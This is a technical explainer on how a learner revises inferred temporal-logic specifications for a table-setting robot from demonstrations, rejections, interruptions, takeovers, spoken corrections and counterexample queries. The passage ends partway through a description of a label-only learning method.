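# Revising inferred temporal specifications from human corrections and counterexamples

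## Traces, formulas and the forms a correction takes

A temporal specification is a rule about the order and timing of events, such as "every pickup leads to a delivery", "an alarm never sounds" or "the plate goes on the table before the bowl". Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages whose sentences are true or false of a recorded run of a system, and use them to verify software, monitor running machines and plan what robots do. Writing the rules by hand takes expertise and is error-prone. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the lack of usable specifications as a major bottleneck.

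A program can instead infer the rule from examples. Someone sets a table, the program searches for a formula that fits this demonstration, and a robot acts on the formula. The formula is often wrong, so the robot does something the person never wanted or avoids something the person would have been happy with. The person objects, and the program has to revise the formula. Most of the difficulty is in this revision, because people rarely express their objections in logic. The program is called the learner, its current formula is the hypothesis, and whoever supplies demonstrations and objections is the teacher.

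### Traces and the logic

Take a robot that can move a plate, a bowl and a fork onto a dining table, an example that comes from Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*. Three atomic propositions, Plate, Bowl and Fork, describe the table. Each is true at a given step if that object stands in its proper place. A trace is the finite sequence of steps in one execution, and each step lists the propositions that are true at that moment. The person demonstrates the task once, starting from an empty table, with the plate first and then the bowl:

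d1 = ∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Bowl}

The robot moves one object at a time, and a placed object stays placed, so the sets in a trace never shrink. Not counting idle steps, there are 16 possible executions: placing nothing (1 way), one object (3 ways), two objects (6 orders) or all three (6 orders).

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for programs that run forever, so its formulas describe infinite sequences. Setting a table ends. For tasks like this one researchers use a finite-trace variant, LTLf, with the same grammar. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build formulas from atomic propositions p with "not", "and" and two temporal operators, X and U:

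φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Number the positions of a trace w from 0 to last, and write w, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true of w at position i". Then:

- w, i ⊨ p if p is in the set at position i.
- w, i ⊨ X φ if i < last and w, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, has w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

"Not" and "and" work as usual. Two shorthands complete the set: F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. On the table, the operators read as follows:

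- X Plate ("next"): the plate is on the table at the next step.
- F Bowl ("eventually"): the bowl is on the table at some step, now or later.
- G ¬Fork ("always"): the fork is off the table at every step.
- ¬Bowl U Plate ("until"): the plate does go down, and the bowl stays off the table until then.

At the last step of d1, the formula X Bowl is false even though the bowl is there, because there is no next step. Some authors therefore call this operator "strong next" and add a "weak next" that is true at the last step. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the Lean proof assistant, gives both. De Giacomo and Vardi also point out that G F φ and F G φ have different meanings over infinite traces but both mean "φ holds at the last step" on a finite one.

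People get until wrong more often than any other operator, even in published papers. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss swaps its two operands, though their formal clause is right. Shah and colleagues require the left-hand side to hold through the step at which the right-hand side becomes true, which the standard definition does not. The two versions give the same verdicts here because there is only one object per step. People can also overlook that ¬Bowl U Plate is false if no plate ever arrives, whereas someone who says "no bowl before the plate" may be content with an empty table. Conjoining F Bowl removes this difference, since a bowl must then arrive and the plate must come before it.

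The until clause is also the reason to use temporal logic for this table. Because placed objects stay placed, a photograph of the finished table is enough to check F Bowl and G ¬Fork, but it doesn't show whether the plate was placed first.

### Automata and signals

Some learners store the rule as a deterministic finite automaton instead of a formula. The automaton has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them final, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. It accepts a trace if reading the trace from the initial state ends in a final one. An automaton for ¬Bowl U Plate needs only three states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there while both objects are off the table. A step that contains Plate moves it to "done", which is final, and a step with Bowl but no Plate moves it to "failed". Once it reaches "done" or "failed", it stays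 there.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that some automata have no equivalent formula, such as one that accepts exactly the traces of even length. They suspect that people avoid automata as specifications because automata look procedural and low-level. A person correcting a formula such as F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork can read and dispute each clause separately, whereas an automaton's states usually have no such labels. Automata are easy to combine, however. *CEDAR* (2026), a system that turns language instructions into automata for agents in physical or simulated settings, combines a learned skill with a learned constraint by accepting exactly the traces that both automata accept. Automata can also include probabilities. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) uses probabilistic automata learned from demonstrations,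 in which likelier traces represent preferred ways of doing the task.

Neither representation, as described so far, handles quantities, but signal temporal logic does. It replaces atomic propositions with conditions on real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, F[0,30] (distance of bowl from its mat < 2 cm) means that the bowl is less than two centimetres from its mat at some point within 30 seconds. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, note that control and robotics researchers prefer signal temporal logic for this reason. They divide the learning methods into those that fit the numbers in a formula whose shape the user fixes in advance and those that search for shape and numbers together. The correction "too slow" might then change the 30 to 20 and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

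### The first formula

Given both good and bad examples, a learner can look for a smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad one violates. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, introduced a way to do this without a fixed template. Demonstrations supply only good examples, and the problem then has no sensible answer without further assumptions. The smallest formula that fits d1 is "true", which accepts everything, while the tightest rule accepts only d1. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, recount Gold's 1967 result that positive examples alone cannot identify such models exactly, even in the limit. They cap the size of the formula to prevent memorisation. Among the fitting formulas under that cap, they pick one for which no other accepts strictly fewer traces, which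 rules out "true".

Other learners rely on the demonstrator's behaviour. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) compares how likely the demonstrator is to satisfy a candidate rule with how often random actions would satisfy it, so satisfying a rule is stronger evidence for it when the rule is hard to satisfy by accident. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) infers that a constraint probably belongs to the task if the demonstrator could have taken a more efficient path by ignoring it but did not.

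Shah and colleagues keep a probability for each candidate formula. Their candidates join three kinds of clause with "and": things that must always hold, things that must eventually happen, and orderings. The table has one of each kind, G ¬Fork, F Bowl and ¬Bowl U Plate. In their example the learner gives probability 0.7 to F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork and 0.3 to the formula with all three clauses. (Their text says that every execution satisfying the shorter formula satisfies the longer one. The implication runs the other way, as their later discussion assumes.)

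Their update rule pushes a learner towards stricter formulas. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula with n clauses gives it a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ, so every repeat of d1 doubles the odds of the three-clause formula against the two-clause one. Five more copies of d1 raise the three-clause formula's probability from 0.3 to about 0.93. If the person has no view on the order and happens to reach for the plate first, the learner becomes confident in a requirement the person does not have. Shah and colleagues suspect this is why their demonstrations-only learner did poorly in simulation.

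Suppose, though, that the person does care about the order and intends all three clauses, while the robot adopts the likelier, shorter formula as its hypothesis. Shah and colleagues' own planner would hedge, placing plate then bowl because that satisfies both candidates. A robot that commits to F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork has nothing to steer it towards that order, and it places the bowl first:

r1 = ∅, {Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}

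| Formula | d1 | r1 | Executions accepted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F Bowl | true | true | 11 |
| ¬Bowl U Plate | true | false | 7 |
| G ¬Fork | true | true | 5 |
| F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork (hypothesis) | true | true | 3 |
| all three clauses (intended) | true | false | 1 |

The until clause fails on r1 because Plate first appears at position 2, so ¬Bowl would have to hold at positions 0 and 1, but the bowl is already down at position 1. Besides d1 and r1, the hypothesis accepts one other execution, in which only a bowl is placed.

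### How people object

The person can make the problem known in several ways.

- A verdict on a finished execution. The robot completes r1 and the person marks it unacceptable.
- An interruption. The person presses stop as soon as the bowl touches the table, and the record breaks off at ∅, {Bowl}.
- A takeover. The person catches the arm while the bowl is still in the gripper, puts the bowl back and guides the arm to place the plate first. The table then passes through the same steps as d1.
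- A trace that the person supplies. Shown the hypothesis, the person answers with a run that exposes it, such as ∅, {Bowl}: the formula allows a bowl with no plate, and the person does not.
- A sentence. "The plate has to go down before the bowl."

These forms of correction differ in what the person must provide and in how much they narrow down the formula. A verdict takes little effort to give, but it shows only whether an execution is acceptable, not why, as Roy and Huang (2026) stress in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their learner therefore adds questions in plain language at two levels. At the coarse level, the teacher names the type of mismatch, such as a wrong order. At the finer level, the teacher names the events and how they should relate. A sentence at the finer level is close to a clause, but someone or something still has to translate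 it, and the translation again raises the problem of whether "before" requires a plate.

In learning theory, the classic form of correction is to supply a trace. The learner presents a hypothesis, and the teacher either approves it or returns a counterexample, a trace that the hypothesis and the teacher classify differently. The theory is simple because it assumes that the teacher never errs and always finds a counterexample if one exists. Roy and Huang doubt that ordinary users can do this, since reading a formula and constructing a counterexample takes formal expertise. In their method, the program builds the traces and the person only labels them. *CEDAR* still has people supply counterexamples when the intended constraint is ambiguous.

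Takeovers come from robotics. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, write that most earlier work treats the corrected motion either as a new demonstration or as something the person prefers to the robot's original motion. In the table example, treating it as a demonstration adds a second copy of d1 to the record and discards the fact that the robot was about to put the bowl down. Treating it as a preference keeps that fact, but ranks d1 above r1 without making r1 unacceptable. Wang and colleagues argue that both approaches miss the person's decision to step in at all, and they study the timing of that decision as evidence in its own right.

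A person can use the same forms to show that a hypothesis is too strict. If the learner had adopted all three clauses but the person did not care about the plate, the robot could place only the bowl and the person could accept the result. Interruption does not seem to serve this purpose, because people do not stop a robot to approve of what it is doing. Labels can also contradict each other, as when the same person rejects r1 on Monday and accepts it on Thursday.

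### Slips of the robot and mistakes in the formula

A correction can reveal a fault in the robot's execution rather than in its formula. Suppose the robot's formula is F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork, and the robot places the plate and then knocks the fork into its place, producing the trace ∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Fork}. The person rejects the run, which also violates the formula because G ¬Fork is false, so the repair belongs in the gripper or the motion planner. With r1, the robot did what its formula permits, so the formula has to change.

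The test is to evaluate the hypothesis on the trace that the person rejected. If the hypothesis also rejects the trace, the complaint gives no reason to revise it. If the hypothesis accepts the trace, the specification is wrong, provided that the label and the record are right. An execution error can hide a specification error. In ∅, {Bowl}, {Bowl, Fork}, the fork alone accounts for the rejection, so the learner gets no sign that the order was also wrong. Sensor errors can also affect the test, because a function assigns true or false to each proposition based on the state of the world. If the camera reports a plate that is not there, the trace itself is wrong.

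People also intervene for reasons that no proposition captures. Wang and colleagues list task progress, the person's expectations, and the motion's dynamics, efficiency and legibility (how easily an onlooker can infer the robot's goal from it). In an earlier study of theirs, people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. Someone might grab the arm because it swings too close to a glass while carrying the bowl, and a learner whose vocabulary is Plate, Bowl and Fork will tend to attribute the grab to the bowl. Wang and colleagues cite work by Bobu and others that treats this as a matter of confidence, giving a correction less weight when nothing the robot can represent explains it well.

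Passing the test does not show that the formula is right, either. *CEDAR* guarantees that a combined behaviour stays within both learned automata, but states explicitly that this does not certify that either automaton captures the original instruction. For example, if the plate must be placed before the bowl but the learned formula is only F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork, a robot can follow the formula for weeks and happen to place the plate first each time, giving nobody a reason to correct it until it places the bowl first.

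## Formal analysis: what a single correction implies about the formula

The robot eventually puts the bowl down first, and the person marks this trace, r1, unacceptable. If the label is right, the intended formula is false on r1, so the learner can discard every formula that accepts r1. Likewise, when the person accepts a trace, the learner can discard every formula that rejects it. The formulas that remain after all the labels so far make up the version space. Neider and Roy call these formulas "consistent" with the labels.

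### Counting what survives

The candidate formulas join some of the clauses F Bowl, G ¬Fork and ¬Bowl U Plate with "and". Each clause can be included or left out, so there are 8 clause sets. The empty set accepts everything, and the full set is what the person intends. The demonstration d1 satisfies all three clauses, so it is consistent with all 8 sets and eliminates none of them.

The execution r1 violates only the until clause, ¬Bowl U Plate, so a clause set accepts r1 exactly when it lacks that clause. Four sets lack it, including the robot's hypothesis F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork. Rejecting r1 rules out those four and leaves the four that contain the clause.

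Now suppose the robot had gone on to place the fork as well:

r2 = ∅, {Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl, Fork}

This run breaks two clauses, and only the empty set and the set containing only F Bowl accept it, so rejecting it leaves 6 sets. Two of them contain the until clause without the fork clause, two contain the fork clause without the until clause, and two contain both. The label doesn't show whether the person objected to the order, the fork or both.

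In general, a trace that breaks v of n candidate clauses is acceptable to 2ⁿ⁻ᵛ clause sets, namely those that avoid all the broken clauses. A rejection removes these sets and an acceptance keeps only these. With three clauses the numbers are:

| Execution | Clauses it breaks | Sets left if rejected | Sets left if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate, bowl (d1) | none | 0 | 8 |
| bowl, plate (r1) | until | 4 | 4 |
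| plate, bowl, fork | fork | 4 | 4 |
| bowl, plate, fork (r2) | until, fork | 6 | 2 |
| fork only | all three | 7 | 1 |

The more an execution gets wrong, the less its rejection tells the learner and the more its acceptance does. A rejection means that at least one of the broken clauses belongs in the formula, whereas an acceptance means that none of them does. (The zero in the first row is a conflict: nothing in this class can reject d1.)

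This asymmetry comes from joining clauses with "and", and it reverses when they are joined with "or". Someone might be content either with a plate placed before the bowl or with no bowl at all. If that person accepts a table with only a plate on it, the run satisfies both alternatives, so the acceptance doesn't show which one was the reason.

### Which way to move

If the hypothesis accepts a trace that the person rejects, it is too permissive on that trace and must be made more specific, while in the opposite case it is too strict and must be made more general. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter, treats learning from positive and negative examples as a search through hypotheses ordered from general to specific. For formulas, "more general" means accepting more traces. When hypotheses are sets of clauses, a learner specialises by adding a clause and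 generalises by dropping one.

The label requires the revised formula to reject r1, but does not require it to be stronger than the old formula overall. Of the four clause sets consistent with this label, only the full set strengthens F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork. The other three contain the until clause but lack F Bowl, G ¬Fork or both, so they accept some executions that the old hypothesis rejected. Keeping the old clauses therefore has to be justified by a separate principle, that a revision should change no more than it must.

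The hypothesis can also accept some sequences it should reject and reject others it should accept. Suppose the person wants the plate before the bowl and doesn't care about forks. Then F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork wrongly accepts r1 and wrongly rejects the sequence plate, bowl, fork. The learner needs one correction of each kind, and the final formula is neither stronger nor weaker than the original.

The two kinds of correction are unlikely to arrive equally often. A robot that faithfully carries out its hypothesis produces only traces that the hypothesis accepts, so its runs can show that the formula is too permissive but never that it is too strict. If the robot has adopted all three clauses and the person would have been happy with a bowl alone, it will lay plate and bowl every day and nobody will have reason to complain. Evidence that the formula is too strict has to come from a slip of the gripper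 that the person turns out not to mind, a deliberate experiment, or a trace that the person produces.

### Which clause to blame

When a rejected trace breaks several candidate clauses, the learner has to decide which of them the person cares about. Winston (1970) addressed the same problem in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, his MIT doctoral thesis, with a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. He chose the negative examples carefully, using "near misses", which are scenes that fall outside the concept but differ from an example of it in very few respects, ideally one.

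Winston went through the steps forty years later in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course. The learner first sees an arch, two uprights with a block on top, and records how the parts relate. Then it sees the same blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The missing support is the only difference, so the learner changes "supports" to "must support". It learns "must not touch" in the same way from a scene with the uprights pushed together. If the teacher paints the top red and still calls it an arch, the learner relaxes the top's colour from "white" to "red or white". The learner always generalises from examples and specialises from near misses, which matches the two directions above.

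On the dining table, r1 is a near miss but r2 is not. Of the 15 executions that the intended formula rejects, 6 break exactly one clause, 8 break two, and one, the fork on its own, breaks all three. A person who labels rejected executions at random would therefore, more often than not, leave it unclear which clause is responsible for the rejection.

The robot's own hypothesis narrows the possibilities, though, because a faithful run satisfies every clause already in the hypothesis and can violate only the missing ones. F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork accepts three executions, and the two unacceptable ones violate only the until clause. r2 could expose a mistake only in a hypothesis that also lacks the fork clause, such as F Bowl. Identifying the violated clause is therefore hardest early on, when the formula is still missing several clauses.

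McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, note that Winston's method required the teacher to label the near misses and to know how the program represented the concept. The second requirement also matters for temporal formulas, because whether a run counts as a near miss depends on which clauses the learner is considering, and a person at a dining table doesn't know which those are. Their program looked for near misses itself by retrieving similar stored examples with different labels. It turned each difference into a tentative condition, then dropped conditions that other accepted examples contradicted. On 60 map regions labelled as straits, isthmuses and the like, the program's best accuracy was 77%, compared with 62% without near misses.

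Even a perfect near miss identifies a single clause only if the learner chooses from a short list of clauses. The traces d1 and r1 differ at one step, but temporal logic can describe that difference in many ways. One is X Plate, "the plate is down at the next step". It accepts d1, rejects r1 and has two subformulas against four for ¬Bowl U Plate, so a learner that looks for the smallest consistent formula will choose it. X Plate then wrongly rejects runs in which the robot waits a moment before it starts. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with a mobile robot and a dangerous region R. One accepted run starts in region A and then stays in B. One rejected run starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The formula "start in A, then stay in B forever" fits both, but it rejects the second run for not starting in A and not staying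 in B, rather than for entering R.

### When the person presses stop

If an interruption comes as the bowl touches the table, the recorded trace is only ∅, {Bowl}. The simplest option is to store it as a complete rejected trace. This does no harm with the three original clauses, because the trace violates only the until clause and leaves the same four sets as r1.

Adding F Plate to the candidate clauses gives 16 clause sets, but only 12 differ in meaning, because ¬Bowl U Plate already implies F Plate. The interrupted record violates both clauses, since the bowl came first and no plate followed. Eight of the 12 formulas are consistent with the rejection, and half of those explain it by the missing plate, even though the plate was missing because the person stopped the robot.

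The mistake can also persist through further corrections. If the learner picks the shorter explanation, it adopts F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork ∧ F Plate. This formula accepts r1, so the robot may well start with the bowl again. If the person stops it at the same point, the learner records the same trace, ∅, {Bowl}. The new formula already rejects that trace, so testing the formula on it gives the learner no reason to revise, and this can repeat indefinitely.

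A better reading treats the record as a bad prefix. A sequence u is a bad prefix for a formula φ if every execution that begins with u violates φ. Under this reading, the interruption rules out every formula that some continuation of ∅, {Bowl} satisfies. This excludes F Plate, because a plate could have followed, and every combination without the until clause, because r1 would satisfy it. The four formulas that contain ¬Bowl U Plate remain.

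The learner can check this without listing all the continuations by running the formula's automaton on u and testing whether any final state is still reachable. For the until clause, ∅, {Bowl} leads to the state "failed", which the automaton cannot leave. For F Plate, the same prefix puts the automaton one step from a final state.

"However it continues" should cover only continuations that are possible in the robot's world. The formula F (Plate ∧ ¬Bowl), "at some point the plate is down and the bowl is not", agrees with the until clause on all 16 executions. In pure logic, though, ∅, {Bowl} is not a bad prefix for this formula, because the bowl could be gone and the plate in place at the next step. A learner that ignores that objects stay put would therefore reject a correct formula.

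The stronger assumption concerns the person. Reading an interruption as a bad prefix supposes that the person stopped the robot because something irreversible had already gone wrong, and there are other reasons to press stop:

- Anticipation. Wang and colleagues describe people stepping in when they believe that a robot is failing or will fail. Someone who stops the arm while the bowl is still in the gripper leaves the record ∅, and every execution on this table begins that way, including d1. Calling ∅ a bad prefix contradicts the demonstration outright. What the person rejected was the next step, so the learner should add it from its own plan before storing anything.
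- Inefficiency. If the robot dithers over an empty table for five minutes, the record is a row of empty sets. No "eventually" clause can have a bad prefix unless it carries a deadline, since the bowl might always arrive later. None of the three clauses explains the stop under the bad-prefix reading, and the version space becomes empty. Storing the record as a complete rejected trace works better here, because F Bowl is indeed false on it. A deadline in signal temporal logic also solves the problem, since a bowl that is due within 30 seconds is irreversibly late after 30.
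- Danger. If the person stopped the arm to save a glass, either reading will still put the blame on whatever object the arm was carrying.

A learner can also avoid committing to one reading by estimating how probable a stop at that moment would be under each candidate formula. Wang and colleagues do this for the goal position of a robot arm. Their model estimates how likely a person with a given goal is to step in at each point of the robot's path, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the observed time into a probability for each goal. Timing improved their early estimates of the goal but did little for precise constraints. The same calculation works for formulas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who want the plate first would stop the robot at the bowl's touchdown 80% of the time, and that people who only want a plate eventually would do so 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. If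 the two formulas started out equally probable, the stop raises the probability of the first to about 89%. A real system would have to measure these percentages. F Plate becomes unlikely instead of impossible, which is safer when the person's motive is in doubt.

The timing of a stop also gives information about the steps before it. Wang and colleagues cite work by Spencer and others that treats the moment of intervention as the boundary between behaviour the person tolerates and behaviour they don't. Suppose the robot places the fork, then the bowl, and the person stops it only at the bowl. If the person was watching and would have reacted at once, the fork was acceptable. That rules out G ¬Fork and leaves two of the original 8 clause sets, the until clause with or without F Bowl. If the person looked up only after the fork was placed, the learner could wrongly conclude that the fork was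 acceptable.

### When the person takes over

In a takeover, the person also shows what should have happened. If someone catches the arm before the bowl lands and guides it to the plate, they produce d1 again. Treated as another demonstration, this eliminates none of the 8 clause sets, since all of them accept d1.

A better record of the takeover is a pair of traces that share a beginning, here ∅. The learner marks what the person did as accepted, and marks the shared beginning plus the robot's next intended step, ∅, {Bowl}, as a bad prefix. This pair leaves only the four sets with the until clause, even when F Plate is among the candidates. The rejected trace should include only the next step because the person probably didn't know the rest of the plan. If the robot had meant to continue with the plate and the fork, rejecting the whole plan would also count against the fork, although the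 person reacted to the bowl.

The accepted trace in a pair can identify which clause caused a rejection when the rejection alone doesn't. Suppose a different person doesn't mind forks, and yesterday the robot ran through r2 and was rejected, which left 6 sets. Today the person takes over at the start, places the plate, hands back control and lets the robot add the bowl and the fork. The accepted trace violates G ¬Fork, which rules out that clause and leaves two sets, both containing the until clause. The two runs form a near miss without anyone having to design one. This works only if the person's silence about the fork was approval.

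Suppose the learner instead treats the takeover as a preference for the corrected motion d1 over the original r1, and each formula is either true or false of a motion. If the preference means "d1 is at least as good as r1", it removes only formulas that accept r1 and reject d1, and there are none. If it means "d1 is strictly better than r1", a formula has to accept d1 and reject r1, which is equivalent to the pair, so the same four sets survive.

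Late takeovers are dangerous to store as demonstrations. Suppose the bowl is already on the table when the person intervenes, lifts it off, places the plate and puts the bowl back:

∅, {Bowl}, ∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Bowl}

The until clause is false on this trace because the bowl was down before any plate. A learner that marks the whole recording as acceptable must therefore delete every formula with the until clause, and it keeps exactly the four sets that the person was trying to rule out. The person was undoing a mistake and would never have chosen this sequence. One remedy is to cut the recording at the undo, accept only what follows it (here, d1 once more) and treat ∅, {Bowl} as a bad prefix. This requires the learner to recognise an undo, which is easy when someone picks a bowl back up and harder when they clean up spilled soup.

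### When the person says what was wrong

A label applies to one trace, while "Never put the bowl down first" applies to all of them, and the learner can impose it on the formula directly. We can measure the difference by dropping the clause list and letting the learner consider all 65,536 possible rules about the table, one for each way of dividing the 16 executions into acceptable and unacceptable. d1 halves the number of rules to 32,768, and rejecting r1 halves it again to 16,384. The sentence bans all five executions that begin with the bowl and leaves 1,024 rules.

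The sentence also identifies the clause at fault. After r2, the label leaves six clause sets. The sentence reduces these to the four that contain the until clause, because it mentions the order but not the fork.

The learner can impose the sentence in two ways. It can require the formula to imply the sentence's meaning, so that no execution the formula accepts starts with the bowl. This removes formulas that are too permissive but still allows X Plate, since a robot that must place the plate immediately never starts with the bowl. Or the learner can constrain the formula's written form by requiring a particular clause. The smallest formula that fits is then usually that clause alone, without X Plate.

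Zhang and colleagues built a tool called ATLAS around this second kind of constraint. Besides accepted and rejected traces, a user can demand, for instance, that the formula mention the region R or have the form G φ. In one of their examples, two processes take turns in a critical section, a stretch of code that only one of them may run at a time. Every run begins with process 0 at its first instruction, so the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction" fits every accepted trace, and more runs won't rule it out. Their analyst instead asks for an invariant, a condition that holds at every step, that mentions the two critical sections as much as possible. ATLAS returns G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means the processes are never both in their critical sections. The analyst needs to know logic to phrase such a request, and the paper names expert specifiers and tool builders as the tool's main users.

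Everyday sentences are often less complete. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, study an agent that must act gently, quickly and so on depending on the object. If the teacher says "no, do it quickly" while the object is a red square, the agent learns what to change but not whether the rule applies to red things, to squares or only to red squares. It adds a unit of evidence to all three rules, weighted by how sure it is of the colour. A later "yes" to a slow action on a red object counts against the rule that red things should be handled quickly. The blame problem therefore also arises within a single sentence, and acceptances again help to resolve it. With a complete sentence, such as "no, when you see red squares do it gently and slowly", the agent gives the stated rules probability 1 because it assumes the teacher is always right.

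The two authors also rely on the fact that a coherent correction has to deny something about the action that prompted it, which lets the learner check its own translation. The formula the learner extracts from the person's words should therefore be false on the rejected run r1, and true on d1 if the demonstration still stands. Translating "the plate has to go down before the bowl" as F Plate ∧ F Bowl fails this check, because that formula is true on r1.

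The check can pass a misreading of the correction. Taken literally, "never put the bowl down first" allows fork, bowl, plate, because the fork goes first. That reading passes because it is false on r1 and true on d1. The person almost certainly meant "not before the plate", which bans two more executions and leaves 256 rules instead of 1,024, but no label so far distinguishes the two readings. A robot that also has a rule about forks won't try fork, bowl, plate, which would distinguish them.

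## Formal analysis: how many counterexamples identify the formula

After a rejection and a sentence, several formulas can still fit everything the person has said. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gave the standard way to ask how many more answers the learner needs. The learner is looking for an unknown set, here the executions that the person would accept, in a list of candidate sets. It can put different kinds of question to a teacher who knows the set:

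- A membership query presents one trace, and the teacher answers yes or no.
- An equivalence query presents a whole hypothesis, which the teacher approves or refutes with a counterexample.
- A subset query asks only whether everything the hypothesis accepts is acceptable. A counterexample is then a trace that the hypothesis accepts and the teacher rejects.

For exact identification, the learner must stop after finitely many questions and name the right set, with only one guess. The method must work whichever counterexample the teacher returns, so the worst case can take many queries. Suppose the teacher accepts exactly one of 16 executions, and the learner has 16 formulas, each accepting a different execution. If the learner proposes "only fork, then plate", the teacher can return that execution as the counterexample. This eliminates only one formula, and the teacher can do the same 15 times.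 If the teacher instead returned the one acceptable execution, the learner could identify the formula immediately. Angluin proves that adding membership queries does not improve the worst case, which is N − 1 queries for N such candidates.

Some classes need far fewer counterexamples. If the learner may propose any set of executions, listed or not, it can propose the set that contains every execution accepted by most of the remaining candidates. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of those candidates. For formulas that join clauses with "and", Angluin shows that this majority vote is the conjunction of all clauses not yet ruled out. Her clauses concern true-or-false variables, but the argument also works for temporal clauses. In the table example, the learner starts with all three clauses, and each counterexample is an acceptable execution that breaks some of them. The learner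 deletes those clauses, so it needs at most three counterexamples. But these counterexamples all show that the hypothesis is too strict, and a robot that faithfully follows its hypothesis never produces such evidence.

### Why automata are easier to learn than formulas

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns finite automata from membership and equivalence queries. It depends on the fact that two beginnings of a trace need different states exactly when some continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. Fisman calls this the residuality property in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*.

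The rule ¬Bowl U Plate shows how this works. Set aside for a moment that the robot moves one object at a time, and ask the person about three beginnings, each with two endings:

| Beginning | Stop there | Continue with {Plate, Bowl} |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | rejected | accepted |
| {Plate} | accepted | accepted |
| {Bowl} | rejected | rejected |

The three rows differ, so the automaton needs at least three states, called "waiting", "done" and "failed" earlier. To find the transitions, the learner extends a beginning by one symbol and looks for the matching row, as described in the lecture slides *Advanced Automata Theory 11 Regular Languages and Learning Theory*. The beginning ∅, {Bowl} has the row "rejected, rejected", so a bowl leads from "waiting" to "failed". If the resulting automaton is wrong, the learner adds new beginnings from the counterexample to the table. The number of queries grows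 only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

No such table exists for formulas, because labels don't show which operators a formula contains. For example, no label can distinguish G F Plate from F G Plate on non-empty finite traces. Neider and Gavran add that automata can express more than the logic can, so a method that uses automata may produce intermediate hypotheses that no formula matches. Formula learners therefore search among whole formulas and count eliminated candidates instead of discovered states.

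### Searching again after every counterexample

The learner in Camacho and McIlraith's *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (2019) uses only equivalence queries. It starts with an empty set of labelled traces and a size limit of 1.

1. The learner looks for a formula within the size limit that fits every labelled trace. If there is none, it raises the limit by one and looks again.
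2. It presents the formula to the teacher.
3. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to the set and goes back to step 1. Otherwise it stops.

A SAT solver searches for the formula by taking a list of constraints on true-or-false variables and finding values that satisfy all of them. Some variables encode which operator or proposition occupies each place in the formula, and others track which parts of the formula have to hold at each step of each trace. Rejected traces are harder to encode, because the solver would have to check that every way of satisfying the formula fails. Camacho and McIlraith instead require the formula's negation to accept the trace, and they obtain the negation by replacing each operator with its opposite.

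Suppose the person cares only about the order, so that the target is ¬Bowl U Plate, and has already demonstrated d1. Camacho and McIlraith count ¬Bowl as one symbol, which gives the target size 3. One possible run is:

| Hypothesis | Size | Counterexample | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Bowl (no bowl at the first step) | 1 | bowl, plate | rejected |
| X Plate | 2 | fork, plate | accepted |
| X ¬Bowl | 2 | fork, bowl, plate | rejected |
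| Plate R ¬Bowl | 3 | nothing placed | rejected |
| ¬Bowl U Plate | 3 | none | |

Plate R ¬Bowl, where R stands for "release", means that no bowl is down up to and including the step when a plate arrives, or at any step if no plate arrives. It differs from the target only when neither a plate nor a bowl appears. Two formulas of size 3 fit the labels at that point, and the solver may return either.

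The search tries smaller formulas first, so the final formula is as small as possible. The search never goes beyond the target's size because the target fits every label. The solver starts over after each counterexample, though, so a new hypothesis need not resemble the previous one.

Camacho and McIlraith prove that the number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the formula, because there are exponentially many formulas of a given size and each counterexample eliminates at least the current hypothesis. For automata the bound is doubly exponential, because a short formula can need a very large automaton. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method needs fewer examples for a particular formula. In a small test on six formulas over three propositions, a simulated teacher needed to return 5 to 11 examples, while the smallest sets of examples that determine the corresponding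 automata had 22 to 42.

### Filtering one list

Roy and Huang do away with both the equivalence query and the repeated search. Their learner asks the person only to label traces:

1. The person labels an initial batch of traces.
2. The learner generates formulas up to a limit on size and on the nesting of temporal operators, building larger ones out of smaller ones. Those that fit the labels form the version space, and a smallest one becomes the hypothesis.
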